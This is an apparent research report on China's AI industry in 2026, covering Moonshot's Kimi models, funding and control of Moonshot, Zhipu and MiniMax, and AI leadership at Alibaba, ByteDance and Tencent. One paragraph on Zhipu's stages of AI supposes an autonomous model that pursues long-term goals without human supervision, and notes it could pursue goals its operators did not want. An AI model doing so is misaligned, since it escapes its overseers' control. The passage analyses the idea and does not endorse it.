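Fortune (2026) reported that, the day after K3's launch, shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9 per cent and shares in Zhipu fell almost 30 per cent. Nvidia fell 1.2 per cent, far less than after R1. Price probably explains much of the difference. R1 was cheap, whereas K3 was a very large model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot did not sell K3 at a discount. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, up from $4 for K2.6. A typical test task cost 94 cents on K3, against $1.04 on GPT-5.6 Sol and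 4 cents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 was a greater threat to companies that sold similar models, such as Zhipu, than to Nvidia.

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. Few people own computers that can run a model that large, so most users pay a cloud company to run it for them. Moonshot's licence lets it profit from this by requiring any company that sells access to K3 and earns more than $20 million a year to make a commercial agreement with Moonshot. The company may owe Moonshot up to 30 per cent of the revenue. In September Moonshot was negotiating revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

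### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October 2026. It is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training that DeepSeek used for R1. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says this training covered hundreds of types of task.

The independent results in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) fit that description. The largest gains came on tasks with many steps. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works through a computer's command line, the score rose from 13 to 67 per cent. Gains were much smaller on tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 47 to 52 per cent, and the score on the physics test CritPt rose from 23 to 25. Moonshot's own figures show the same weakness, with K3.1 Pro scoring 38 per cent on a scientific computing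 test and GPT-6 Astra scoring 68.

K3.1 Pro came fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 55 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. K3 scored 57 in July, but the index has changed since then, and K3 scores 44 on the new version. Some X users alleged that influencers had been paid to promote K3.1 Pro, but that would not affect these scores. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot also cut the price by a third and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the weights were out by 5 November. K3.1 Pro appears to have been Moonshot's newest model at the start of December.

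### Revenue and valuation

Moonshot earns money from chatbot subscriptions and from developers who pay to use its models. Its annual recurring revenue, roughly a month's subscription and usage income multiplied by 12, reached $200 million in April 2026 and $300 million in June, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Zhipu, by comparison, was on course for $1 billion of sales a year.

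Sales probably rose after K3. Sacra's profile, *Moonshot AI*, says that more than 70 per cent of new users then came from outside China, and that overseas revenue had already passed domestic revenue in February. It also puts 2026 revenue at $1 billion. That is hard to believe as a calendar-year total, since Moonshot would have had to earn over $140 million a month from July, nearly six times its June rate. The figure may be one month's revenue annualised.

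Moonshot's valuation rose much faster than its revenue.

| Date | Money raised | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $60 million | $300 million |
| February 2024 | $1 billion, led by Alibaba | $2.5 billion |
| August 2024 | $300 million, with Tencent among the investors | $3.3 billion |
| End of 2025 | $500 million | About $4.3 billion |
| May 2026 | Over $2 billion, from Meituan, China Mobile and others | – |
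| July 2026 | – | $30 billion to $35 billion |
| September–October 2026 | – | About $50 billion |

Reports differ on Moonshot's valuation in the July round. *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who put it at $30 billion, while *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) relays a figure of $31.5 billion. Later reports gave $35 billion, perhaps because they included the new money. At a valuation of $50 billion, investors were paying about 167 times June's annual recurring revenue.

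### Who controls Moonshot?

Alibaba, the largest early outside investor, reportedly put in about $800 million in 2024 for 36 per cent of the company. If it bought no more shares, the next two rounds would have reduced its stake to about 29 per cent by the end of 2025, and the 2026 rounds would have reduced it further. Alibaba also competes with Moonshot, and previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model three days after K3 came out. Other investors include Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China. Their current stakes are not public.

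Yang owns about 51.8 per cent of Moonshot's company in China, according to Caixin Global, but his stake in the whole business appears to be smaller. In September 2025 the founders owned the Beijing company directly, while a Cayman Islands parent, where outside investors usually hold shares, owned other operations. If Alibaba really took 36 per cent in 2024, the founders, staff and earliest backers together would have had only about 51 per cent by the end of 2025, before the much larger funding rounds of 2026.

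Yang is Moonshot's founder, chief executive and majority owner, and he probably runs the company in practice. But there is no public evidence that his voting control comes close to Liang's near-total control at DeepSeek. Moonshot has not disclosed whether Yang's shares carry extra votes, or whether Alibaba or any other investor can veto major decisions.

The listing documents should settle this, but they are still private. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* relayed a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that Moonshot had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing at the start of September 2026. Moonshot declined to comment, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) noted that it had denied a similar rumour in August. By then, it had overhauled its offshore structure to satisfy Chinese regulators. A week later, Ruberry's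 *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) reported that the company was also considering Shanghai because it needed cash and Hong Kong had a long queue of applicants.

The first reports of the filing gave a target of $3 billion. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by October the target was as much as $5 billion, with a listing planned for the first quarter of 2027. The date and amount could still change because Chinese agencies have opened data-security investigations into Moonshot and DeepSeek, after Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling its Claude models.

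## Who runs Zhipu and MiniMax, the first to list their shares?

Zhang Peng runs Zhipu, and Yan Junjie runs MiniMax, which he founded after several years at SenseTime, a Chinese maker of image-recognition software. Each company was worth about HK$50 billion ($6.5 billion) when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By September, Zhipu was worth about five times as much as MiniMax, although its revenue was only about a fifth higher. Both companies must now publish accounts and name their largest shareholders, so outsiders know far more about their finances than about DeepSeek's or Moonshot's.

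### How a Tsinghua laboratory became Zhipu

The people who founded Zhipu in 2019 came from Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, where Tang Jie, a computer science professor, had built AMiner. The company listed under the English name Knowledge Atlas and had become Z.AI by August 2026.

GLM stands for "general language model". In the original 2021 method, the researchers removed stretches of text and trained the model to fill them in, one token at a time. GLM learned from the words after a gap as well as those before it, whereas OpenAI's GPT models learned only to continue a text from left to right. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Tsinghua and Zhipu published the weights of GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters.

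Tang is Zhipu's chief scientist and still teaches at Tsinghua. Zhang Peng, who also worked on AMiner, is chief executive. Liu Debing is chairman, and Li Juanzi, another Tsinghua professor from the same laboratory, is a non-executive director. Tang had no seat on the board in January 2026, according to the Hong Kong financial data service etnet. His influence comes from his standing as founder and scientist and his 6.1 per cent stake.

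Liu had the largest declared interest, at 20.8 per cent. He may not own all of it, because Hong Kong's disclosure rules also count shares that a person controls through companies or partnerships. The investment firm Legend Capital held 6.2 per cent, the delivery company Meituan 3.9 per cent and the payments company Ant Group 3.7 per cent.

The state's money in Zhipu is spread across smaller stakes. Investment companies owned by local governments in Beijing, Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai bought shares before the listing, and a fund that Legend Capital manages for China's national social security fund invested in 2023. None of the local investors is among the five largest shareholders. Local governments also buy AI systems, so they can matter to Zhipu as customers as well as owners.

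### From government contracts to coding

Zhipu first made its money by installing models on the computers of Chinese government bodies, state firms and large companies that wanted to keep their data on their own premises. Its engineers adapted the model for each customer. Revenue grew from 57 million yuan in 2022 to 312 million yuan ($43 million) in 2024, according to prospectus figures reproduced by the broker uSMART. The net loss grew much faster, from 144 million yuan to almost 3 billion.

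Revenue from this on-premises work fell from 162 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to about 129 million in the first half of 2026, according to Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Over the same period, revenue from customers who use the models on Zhipu's servers rose from 29 million yuan to 825 million, which is 86.5 per cent of total revenue. These customers mostly connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model.

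Coding made the difference because programmers began giving long tasks to AI agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots do. Zhang Peng said in March that Zhipu had raised its API prices by 83 per cent in the first quarter and that usage had still grown by 400 per cent, according to TMTPost's *大模型“双雄”回A记*.

Zhipu keeps less of each yuan it earns this way, because every request uses computing power. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 50 per cent to 26 per cent in a year. But the online business's own margin rose from slightly below zero to 25 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026).

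Zhipu also had trouble getting enough computing power. It apologised for unreliable service after releasing GLM-5 in February. By August it was using more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips to run finished models (as opposed to training new ones). It said the cost of processing a token had fallen by 80 per cent since the start of the year.

GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in stages from August, has the same design and number of parameters as GLM-5.2. Zhipu spent a month giving it more reinforcement learning on long tasks, as Moonshot later did to turn Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. In Zhipu's own coding test, GLM-5.3 completed over 50 per cent more tasks than GLM-5.2. On Artificial Analysis's independent Intelligence Index, the GLM series rose from 32 to 60 in about 11 months, while the cost of a typical test task stayed near 20 cents.

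### Tang Jie's letter on AGI

On 11 July 2026 Tang told staff in an internal letter that Zhipu would spend the next two years investing in frontier research and "would not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications", according to *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026). Tang defined AGI as AI that captures the sum of all human intelligence. In its interim results, Zhipu adds that such a system should produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity, a much higher standard than matching an ordinary professional.

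Two days before the letter, Zhipu started selling new shares to raise HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), according to Cao (2026) in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*. The letter therefore also showed investors what their money was for.

Tang ruled out chasing quick profits from applications, but Zhipu earns most of its revenue by selling access to its models and is expanding that business as fast as it can. It sums up its strategy by saying that the commercial value of AGI equals the highest intelligence a model can reach multiplied by the number of tokens customers use. On this view, better research leads to more sales, so putting AGI first costs the company little as long as customers keep paying for each improvement. Research spending was already more than twice revenue in the first half of the year. If sales stalled, shareholders would have no formal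 promise to enforce, because Tang made the commitment in a letter to employees.

Zhipu also sets out five stages of AI: chat, coding, agents, "co-work" and autonomous AI. At the co-work stage, a model produces work that a professional only has to review. At the autonomous stage, it pursues long-term goals without human supervision. Zhipu says that to reach this last stage, a model must be able to judge whether its own output is correct. This is a test of reliability, and a model could pass it and still pursue goals its operators did not want.

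### Yan Junjie and MiniMax

Yan earned his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and rose to vice-president at SenseTime. He registered MiniMax in the Cayman Islands in June 2021 and initially owned 98.5 per cent of it. Two of the other executive directors, Yun Yeyi and Zhou Yucong, also came from SenseTime.

While Zhipu worked for Chinese institutions, MiniMax sold apps to consumers. Talkie, which lets people chat with invented characters, and Hailuo AI, which makes short videos from written descriptions, each brought in about a third of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Customers outside mainland China supplied 73 per cent of revenue in that period, and Singapore and the United States were the largest foreign markets, according to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*.

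MiniMax has since moved towards selling to businesses and software developers. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that these customers accounted for 63 per cent of revenue, up from 30 per cent a year earlier. The foreign share of revenue fell from 72 to 61 per cent, although foreign revenue more than tripled. Yan said in August that annual recurring revenue had passed $800 million, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026). That implies about $67 million a month, compared with an average of $19 million in the first half of the year. Either sales rose sharply over the summer or the measure overstates them, and the full-year accounts should show which.

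Yan keeps control of MiniMax through weighted voting rights. Each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share one, as Lei Diwang's *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (2026) explains. After a share sale in July 2026, MiniMax had 81.1 million Class B and 268.1 million Class A shares, carrying 1,079 million votes in total. According to MiniMax's pre-listing document, the companies through which Yan controls it were due to hold 74.1 million Class B and 5 million Class A shares after the listing. If those holdings have not changed, they make up 23 per cent of the shares and carry 69 per cent of the votes.

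Hong Kong's listing rules limit this power by giving every share one vote on a few matters, such as changing the company's constitution or appointing independent directors. Yan's companies have only 23 per cent of those votes. He still has a strong position because he is both chairman and chief executive. Hong Kong's governance code recommends separating those posts, and MiniMax has to explain each year why it combines them.

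Alibaba was MiniMax's largest identified outside shareholder before the listing, with 13.7 per cent of the shares but 3.6 per cent of the votes. Chen Yingjie, who heads Alibaba's strategic investment department, sits on MiniMax's board. Alibaba also buys access to MiniMax's models while developing its own.

### The two companies compared

The table gives revenue, research spending and losses for the first half of 2026. The adjusted loss leaves out items such as staff share awards and changes in the recorded value of shares and bonds.

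| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Place of registration | Mainland China | Cayman Islands |
| Chairman | Liu Debing | Yan Junjie |
| Chief executive | Zhang Peng | Yan Junjie |
| Board | 9 members, 3 of them independent | 9 members, 3 of them independent |
| Control | One vote per share, no majority holder | Yan, with about 69% of votes |
| Largest shareholders | Liu 20.8%, Legend Capital 6.2%, Tang Jie 6.1% (January 2026) | Yan's companies about 23% (July 2026), Alibaba 13.7% (December 2025) |
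| Revenue | $142 million, up 400% | $117 million, up 283% |
| Research spending | $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $292 million | $293 million |
| Staff | 883 (January 2026) | 568 (June 2026) |
| Value at listing | HK$51 billion | Up to HK$50.4 billion |
| Highest value | Over HK$1 trillion (June 2026) | Over HK$380 billion (March 2026) |
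| Latest value found | About HK$549 billion (1 September 2026) | HK$46.7 billion (3 December 2026) |

The listing values come from the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) and Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. Zhipu's staff count comes from Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026). Zhipu's September value is its share price of HK$1,230 multiplied by the 446 million shares it had in early July, so it excludes any new shares from that month's sale.

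Both companies reported a smaller net loss than a year earlier, but neither was spending less. MiniMax's loss in the first half of 2025 included $254 million that it never paid out. Before the listing, its accounts treated investors' preferred shares as a debt, which grew as the shares became more valuable. Excluding such items, MiniMax's loss more than doubled and Zhipu's rose by 12 per cent.

### Why the share prices diverged

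Investors preferred MiniMax at first. Its shares rose 109 per cent on their first day, compared with about 13 per cent for Zhipu's, because a consumer business with foreign customers seemed to have more room to grow. MiniMax's shares peaked in March at HK$1,333, eight times the offer price. TMTPost attributes investors' later shift towards Zhipu to the rise of AI agents and of Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses. Investors wanted a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic, and Zhipu looked like one because it had business customers and coding models.

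Zhipu's rise accelerated when it released GLM-5.2 on 17 June 2026. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) reports that the model ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in web development skills. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) also links the rise to the shutdown of Fable 5 that month, which left room for a rival. By 22 June investors valued Zhipu at over HK$1 trillion ($128 billion), more than 1,000 times its 2025 revenue.

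Few people could sell Zhipu's shares at that price. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asks whether the rally reflected a real advance in technology or a shortage of tradable shares. The shortage seems to have mattered a great deal. Zhipu sold 37.4 million shares in its offering, about 8 per cent of the company, and 25.7 million shares were under a lock-up, which barred their holders from selling for six months after the listing. If those were shares that large investors had bought in the offering, as is usual, only 3 or 4 per cent of the company could be traded in June, and a few eager buyers could move the price a long way.

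The lock-ups ended on 7 and 8 July. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, reports that 150 million of MiniMax's 314 million shares, or 48 per cent, became tradable, compared with under 6 per cent of Zhipu's. This is largely because the companies are registered in different places. Zhipu is registered in mainland China, where the law bars shareholders from selling shares issued before a listing until a year after it. MiniMax is registered in the Cayman Islands, so its early investors were bound only by the lock-up period they had agreed to.

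MiniMax added to the supply by selling 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each. On 13 July, the first trading day after it announced the sale, its shares fell 17 per cent to HK$222.80, below the price of the new shares. Other AI shares also fell that day, so the lock-up and the sale were not the only causes, but Zhipu's price hardly moved.

The accounts published in August give less reason for such a gap. The two companies' revenues and research budgets were similar, and MiniMax, like Zhipu, now earned most of its money from businesses. TMTPost had worried in June about MiniMax's dependence on advertising to win users, but MiniMax's selling costs fell from $33 million to $27 million while its revenue nearly quadrupled. Zhipu had higher margins and faster growth, but part of its higher valuation probably came from the small number of shares on sale. That advantage will shrink in January 2027,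 when lock-ups end on about 40 per cent of its shares.

MiniMax's shares recovered to HK$314 in late August but then fell again. The company's market value on 3 December implies a price of about HK$134 a share, below the offer price of HK$165. If that market value counts only the listed Class A shares, the price was about HK$174.

In July MiniMax also borrowed HK$6.5 billion through convertible bonds, which pay no interest but which lenders can exchange for shares at HK$335 each. Lenders have no reason to do so while the shares trade far below that price, and if they don't exchange the bonds, MiniMax will have to repay the money in 2027.

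### Why both want a mainland listing

MiniMax announced on 31 May 2026 that it would prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and Zhipu announced a similar plan the next day. Zhipu wants to raise 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) and spend 12 billion of it on GLM-6, later models and computing power. Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas* (2026) attributes the plan, which came only five months after Zhipu's Hong Kong listing, to the company's need for capital.

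MiniMax is less short of money. It had $1.3 billion in cash and investments at the end of June and raised about $2 billion in July, enough to cover its adjusted losses at the first-half rate for more than five years. But its research spending more than doubled in a year, and a company that holds its spending steady will probably fall behind rivals such as DeepSeek, which raised about $23 billion in 2026.

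Mainland investors may also pay more. TMTPost says they favour companies that help China replace foreign technology, whereas Hong Kong's investors care more about global growth. Zhipu appeals to mainland investors because it runs its models on Chinese chips and has long worked for government customers. 배 (2026), in *[中 하드테크 IPO 빅뱅] ⑧'즈푸AI', 20배 급등 투자스토리 이어갈까* reports that some in the market think Zhipu wants to raise its value by drawing on both groups.

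By 18 June Zhipu had completed the coaching in listing rules that mainland regulators require, according to Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026). MiniMax was just starting it. Investors in Shanghai may be less eager than those in Hong Kong, where the two companies had no listed rivals of their kind, because DeepSeek and perhaps Moonshot may soon be competing for the same money.

### What they told investors about risk

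A company listing in Hong Kong uses its prospectus to warn investors about what could reduce the value of their shares, so the prospectus covers harm to the public mainly as a cause of lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Zhipu warned mainly about competition and rapid technical change, its dependence on other companies' computing infrastructure, and new Chinese AI rules that could raise its costs.

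MiniMax warned investors that it had lost money since it began and might continue to for the foreseeable future. It also told them that Yan's interests might differ from theirs and that he could outvote them. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in September 2025, alleging that Hailuo AI copied their characters. MiniMax said in August 2026 that it could not predict the outcome of its intellectual property cases and had set aside no money for them.

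The US government put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities*), and Zhipu excluded US investors from its share offering a year later. MiniMax is more exposed to US policy through its customers. The United States supplied about a fifth of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, so a US ban on Chinese AI services would hurt it far more than a company that sells mostly in China.

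Zhipu presents its model's ability to find software flaws, which is dangerous, as a source of growth. It reported in its interim results that the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding and reproducing such flaws, which is higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The company is turning this skill into a product called Cybersecurity Co-work. Defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses, but attackers can use the same skill to break into systems.

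## Who leads AI at Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei?

The chief executives of Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu have taken direct charge of their companies' AI models. Eddie Wu has led Alibaba's model unit since June 2026, and Liang Rubo took over ByteDance's on 8 December 2026. The heads of Baidu's two model departments have reported to Robin Li since November 2025. Tencent put Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, in charge of its models. Huawei also builds models, but other Chinese developers depend on it mainly for chips.

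| Group | Who decides on AI | Who runs model development | Recent language model | Posts as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, chief executive | Wu, with Liu Dayiheng in charge of Qwen's language models | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Autumn 2026 |
| ByteDance | Zhang Yiming, founder, and Liang Rubo, chief executive | Liang | Doubao Seed 2.1 (June 2026) | December 2026 |
| Tencent | Pony Ma, chief executive, and Martin Lau, president | Yao Shunyu | Hy3 preview (April 2026) | Spring 2026 |
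| Baidu | Robin Li, chief executive | Wu Tian and Jia Lei | ERNIE 5.0 (January 2026) | January 2026 |
| Huawei | Ren Zhengfei, founder, and the rotating chairs | Huawei Cloud and Noah's Ark Lab | openPangu Ultra MoE (2025) | Late 2025 |

The last three rows are older than the first two, and Tencent, Baidu and Huawei have probably released newer models since.

### Alibaba

Wu was one of Alibaba's 18 founders and has been chief executive since September 2023. In February 2025 he told investors that AGI was the company's main goal and promised to spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. By November 2025 he thought that sum might be too small.

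Wu set out his programme in a speech in September 2025. In the first stage, models learn from human writing and can answer questions. In the second, they use tools and act on people's behalf. In the third, they learn directly from the physical world and improve themselves, eventually surpassing humans. He also predicted that only five or six very large cloud companies would survive worldwide. His programme is therefore also an argument for investing in Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computers and sells access to Qwen.

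Lin Junyang was technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, and its best-known member among foreign developers, until he resigned in March 2026. Chinese media linked his exit to a plan to divide the team by stage of training, which would have reduced his responsibilities. He later founded a start-up, Pragmatik Labs. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and a former Microsoft engineer, temporarily took over Qwen.

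Alibaba then reorganised its AI work three times in about three months. In March it put its AI businesses into a new group, Alibaba Token Hub. In April it created a technology committee and made Zhou its chief AI architect. In June it merged Tongyi Lab, which develops Qwen, with a laboratory from its shopping business that built the video model Happy Horse. Wu himself leads the merged unit, Token Foundry, according to *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (Chen, 2026). Zhou became Alibaba's chief scientist and head of a new institute for long-term research.

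An opinion column, DoNews' *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026), argues that Zhou's titles grew grander as his power shrank. In 2025 he presented seven new models at Alibaba's annual cloud conference. A year later he was not on the programme, and four speakers shared his old slot. The column is right that he lost power, since the teams he used to run now belong to Wu's unit. But his absence from the conference is weak evidence, and Alibaba has denied that he was leaving.

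Liu Dayiheng became head of Qwen's language models in September 2026. Two employees confirmed the appointment to The Information (*Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*). Liu finished his doctorate at Sichuan University in 2020, joined Alibaba the next year and worked on most of the main Qwen models. When Lin left, Liu was already running pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. He was also looking after the coding team and post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, according to *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (杨, 2026).

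Post-training at Qwen now has its own head, Zhou Hao, who came from Google DeepMind. In late November the Qwen team denied an online report that he had left and said it would sue the publisher, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

### Why Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed

Alibaba built Qwen's reputation on open weights, but it has usually withheld the weights of its largest models, the "Max" series, most recently Qwen4-Max. After Lin resigned in March, Wu told staff that Alibaba would keep its open-model strategy. Withholding Qwen4-Max's weights is consistent with that promise only if the promise never covered the strongest models.

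Alibaba most likely keeps Qwen4-Max's weights private to protect its cloud sales. The research firm IDC put Alibaba Cloud's share of China's market for language models sold as an online service at 46.6 per cent in October 2026, according to a headline carried by 第一财经 alongside *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026). If Alibaba published the weights, competing cloud companies could host the model and take some of those sales. Moonshot has no cloud business to protect, and its licence for Kimi K3 lets it claim part of what companies earn from hosting the model.

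Leaders of Chinese laboratories similarly told Graylin and colleagues in July that Alibaba's closed models were a business decision and that the government had not pressed anyone to withhold weights. But Reuters and the Financial Times reported the same month that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. The conversations also took place four months before the release of Qwen4-Max, so they cannot rule out official pressure on that release.

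### ByteDance

Zhang Yiming handed the job of ByteDance chief executive to Liang Rubo, a co-founder and his former university roommate, in 2021. Zhang still makes important research decisions. In July 2026 he reportedly told Seed, the lab that builds ByteDance's models, that it would not use distillation to improve them (TechNode, *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation*, 2026).

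Wu Yonghui, who is not related to Alibaba's Eddie Wu, joined Seed from Google DeepMind in February 2025. He had spent 17 years at Google, where he was first author of the 2016 paper on the neural network behind Google Translate and later worked on Gemini. He first led Seed's basic research and became head of the whole laboratory in October 2025.

He held that post for 14 months. On 8 December 2026 Liang became head of Seed while remaining chief executive. Wu is now one of nine named Seed leaders who report to Liang, according to the list in 李's *梁汝波挂帅Seed* (2026). A commentary on the business site Huxiu calls this a demotion and speculates that Seed's weak year was the cause (虎嗅网, *梁汝波亲自下场，字节大换血*, 2026). In his letter to staff, Liang criticises no one and says ByteDance's products all turn computing power into intelligence and should share the same engineers, data and infrastructure.

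ByteDance's leaders have been frank about the weak year. At a staff meeting in August, Liang said that Doubao remained competitive and that the video model Seedance was among the best in the world, but that foreign companies had extended their lead in language models. Zhang told AI staff in November that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up before 2029 or 2030. According to The Information's *ByteDance CEO Takes Direct Control of AI Division*, Liang's takeover was also meant to help ByteDance catch up with Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have far less money.

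#### The decision not to distil

Zhu Wenjia, one of Seed's leaders, explained the policy on distillation in a talk on 3 December, which 邓 and 张 (2026) summarised in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*. He agreed that distillation was the easiest way to release a strong model within months. But if a team adds several trillion tokens of another model's answers during post-training, he said, its model's scores rise and the team can no longer tell whether its own pretraining was good. The team also doesn't learn how the other company produced those answers. Zhu expects distillation to become less useful because future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text.

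The policy has drawbacks. Doubao 2.2, expected in August, had not appeared by 7 December, according to *ByteDance reorganizes for AI and bets on homegrown models* (Lucia, 2026). That left Doubao Seed 2.1, released in June, as Seed's newest main language model. ByteDance said it had the top score on GDPval, a test of professional work, according to *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026). Zhu admitted that ByteDance could be badly hurt by building everything itself if it failed to reach the frontier. Outsiders can't easily check that Seed follows the policy, though ByteDance was not among the three Chinese companies Anthropic accused of distilling Claude.

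Zhang considers a shortage of training data Seed's most urgent problem. Zhu cited industry guesses that the leading US laboratories pretrain on close to 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use, and that at least half of those tokens are generated by models. He said that producing 100 trillion usable tokens with models might require generating 1,000 trillion. Generating that much text takes computing power, so if he is right, companies that lack computing power will also lack data.

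#### What ByteDance spends

In May, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance's management was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027. The company spent about $25 billion in 2025. ByteDance is reportedly pretraining a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3.

Zhu said that ByteDance had not invested in any other developer of general-purpose models, because it wanted to put all its resources into Seed. He also expects Chinese chips to become important for large training runs. Seed has already pretrained one model family, Seed-OSS, on Chinese chips, but the Seed-OSS model it published in 2025 has only 36 billion parameters. Training a model a hundred times larger requires keeping far more chips working together without failures.

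ByteDance can release new models to a very large audience. The research firm QuestMobile estimated that Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, and it reportedly had more than 100 million daily users by December 2025. An office version, Doubao Work, came out in August 2026. By 18 November it had more than 8 million daily users and over 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in annual recurring revenue from businesses, about as much as Moonshot had from all its products in June. Doubao Work is built around Feishu, ByteDance's existing office software, so some of those customers were probably already paying ByteDance.

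#### Departures from Seed

More than 70 people left ByteDance's Seed in the year to April 2026, and about 30 of them took AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent, according to a summary on DoNews' *字节Seed* page. Others started companies. Huang Wenhao, who ran model evaluation, left in the autumn, shortly after Seed set up a separate department for alignment and preparedness, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026).

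Reports conflict on whether Zhou Chang has left ByteDance, where he led Seed's work on images, video and robots. He had earlier worked on Qwen at Alibaba. 凤凰网科技's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026) relayed a report on 31 October that he had left to start a company. Five days earlier, a person close to ByteDance had denied it. The Huxiu commentary identifies him as "Shi Guang", one of the nine leaders in the December list, which would mean he stayed and gained new duties. No other account of the reorganisation does so, and it may be a mistake.

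Zeng Yan, who was born in 1997, joined ByteDance as a graduate in 2021 and did much of the work on Seedance 2.0. She now leads Seedance, and in December she also took over the model team behind Jimeng, ByteDance's app for making images and video.

ByteDance gives Seed staff separate share awards, known as "Doubao shares", to keep its researchers. In 2025 it also set up a long-term research group, Seed Edge, whose members have no performance targets. The group's work includes Ouro, a model that runs text through the same layers several times to do more computation without adding parameters.

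### Tencent

Tencent's apps were more successful than its AI models. When DeepSeek's R1 became popular in early 2025, Tencent added it to its Yuanbao chatbot alongside its own Hunyuan models. Yuanbao gained millions of users, but Tencent still lacked a leading model.

In December 2025 Tencent named Yao Shunyu, then in his late twenties, its chief AI scientist. He had studied computer science at Tsinghua, completed a doctorate at Princeton and worked on AI agents at OpenAI. His best-known paper, *ReAct* (2022), describes how to make a language model alternate between reasoning and action. The model writes down what information it needs, uses a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and reasons again. Most AI agents now work in a similar way.

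Yao has an unusual combination of roles at Tencent. As chief scientist, he reports to Martin Lau, the company's president. He also heads the departments responsible for language models and the infrastructure used to train them, and in that role he reports to Lu Shan, who runs the engineering group. Pony Ma, a founder, remains chairman and chief executive.

The rebuilt team's first large study, a benchmark called *CL-bench* (2026), tests whether models can learn something new from a long document and apply it. The ten models tested solved 17 per cent of the tasks on average. The subject fits Yao's view, set out in a 2025 essay, that AI researchers know how to train models to do well on tests and now need tests that resemble real work.

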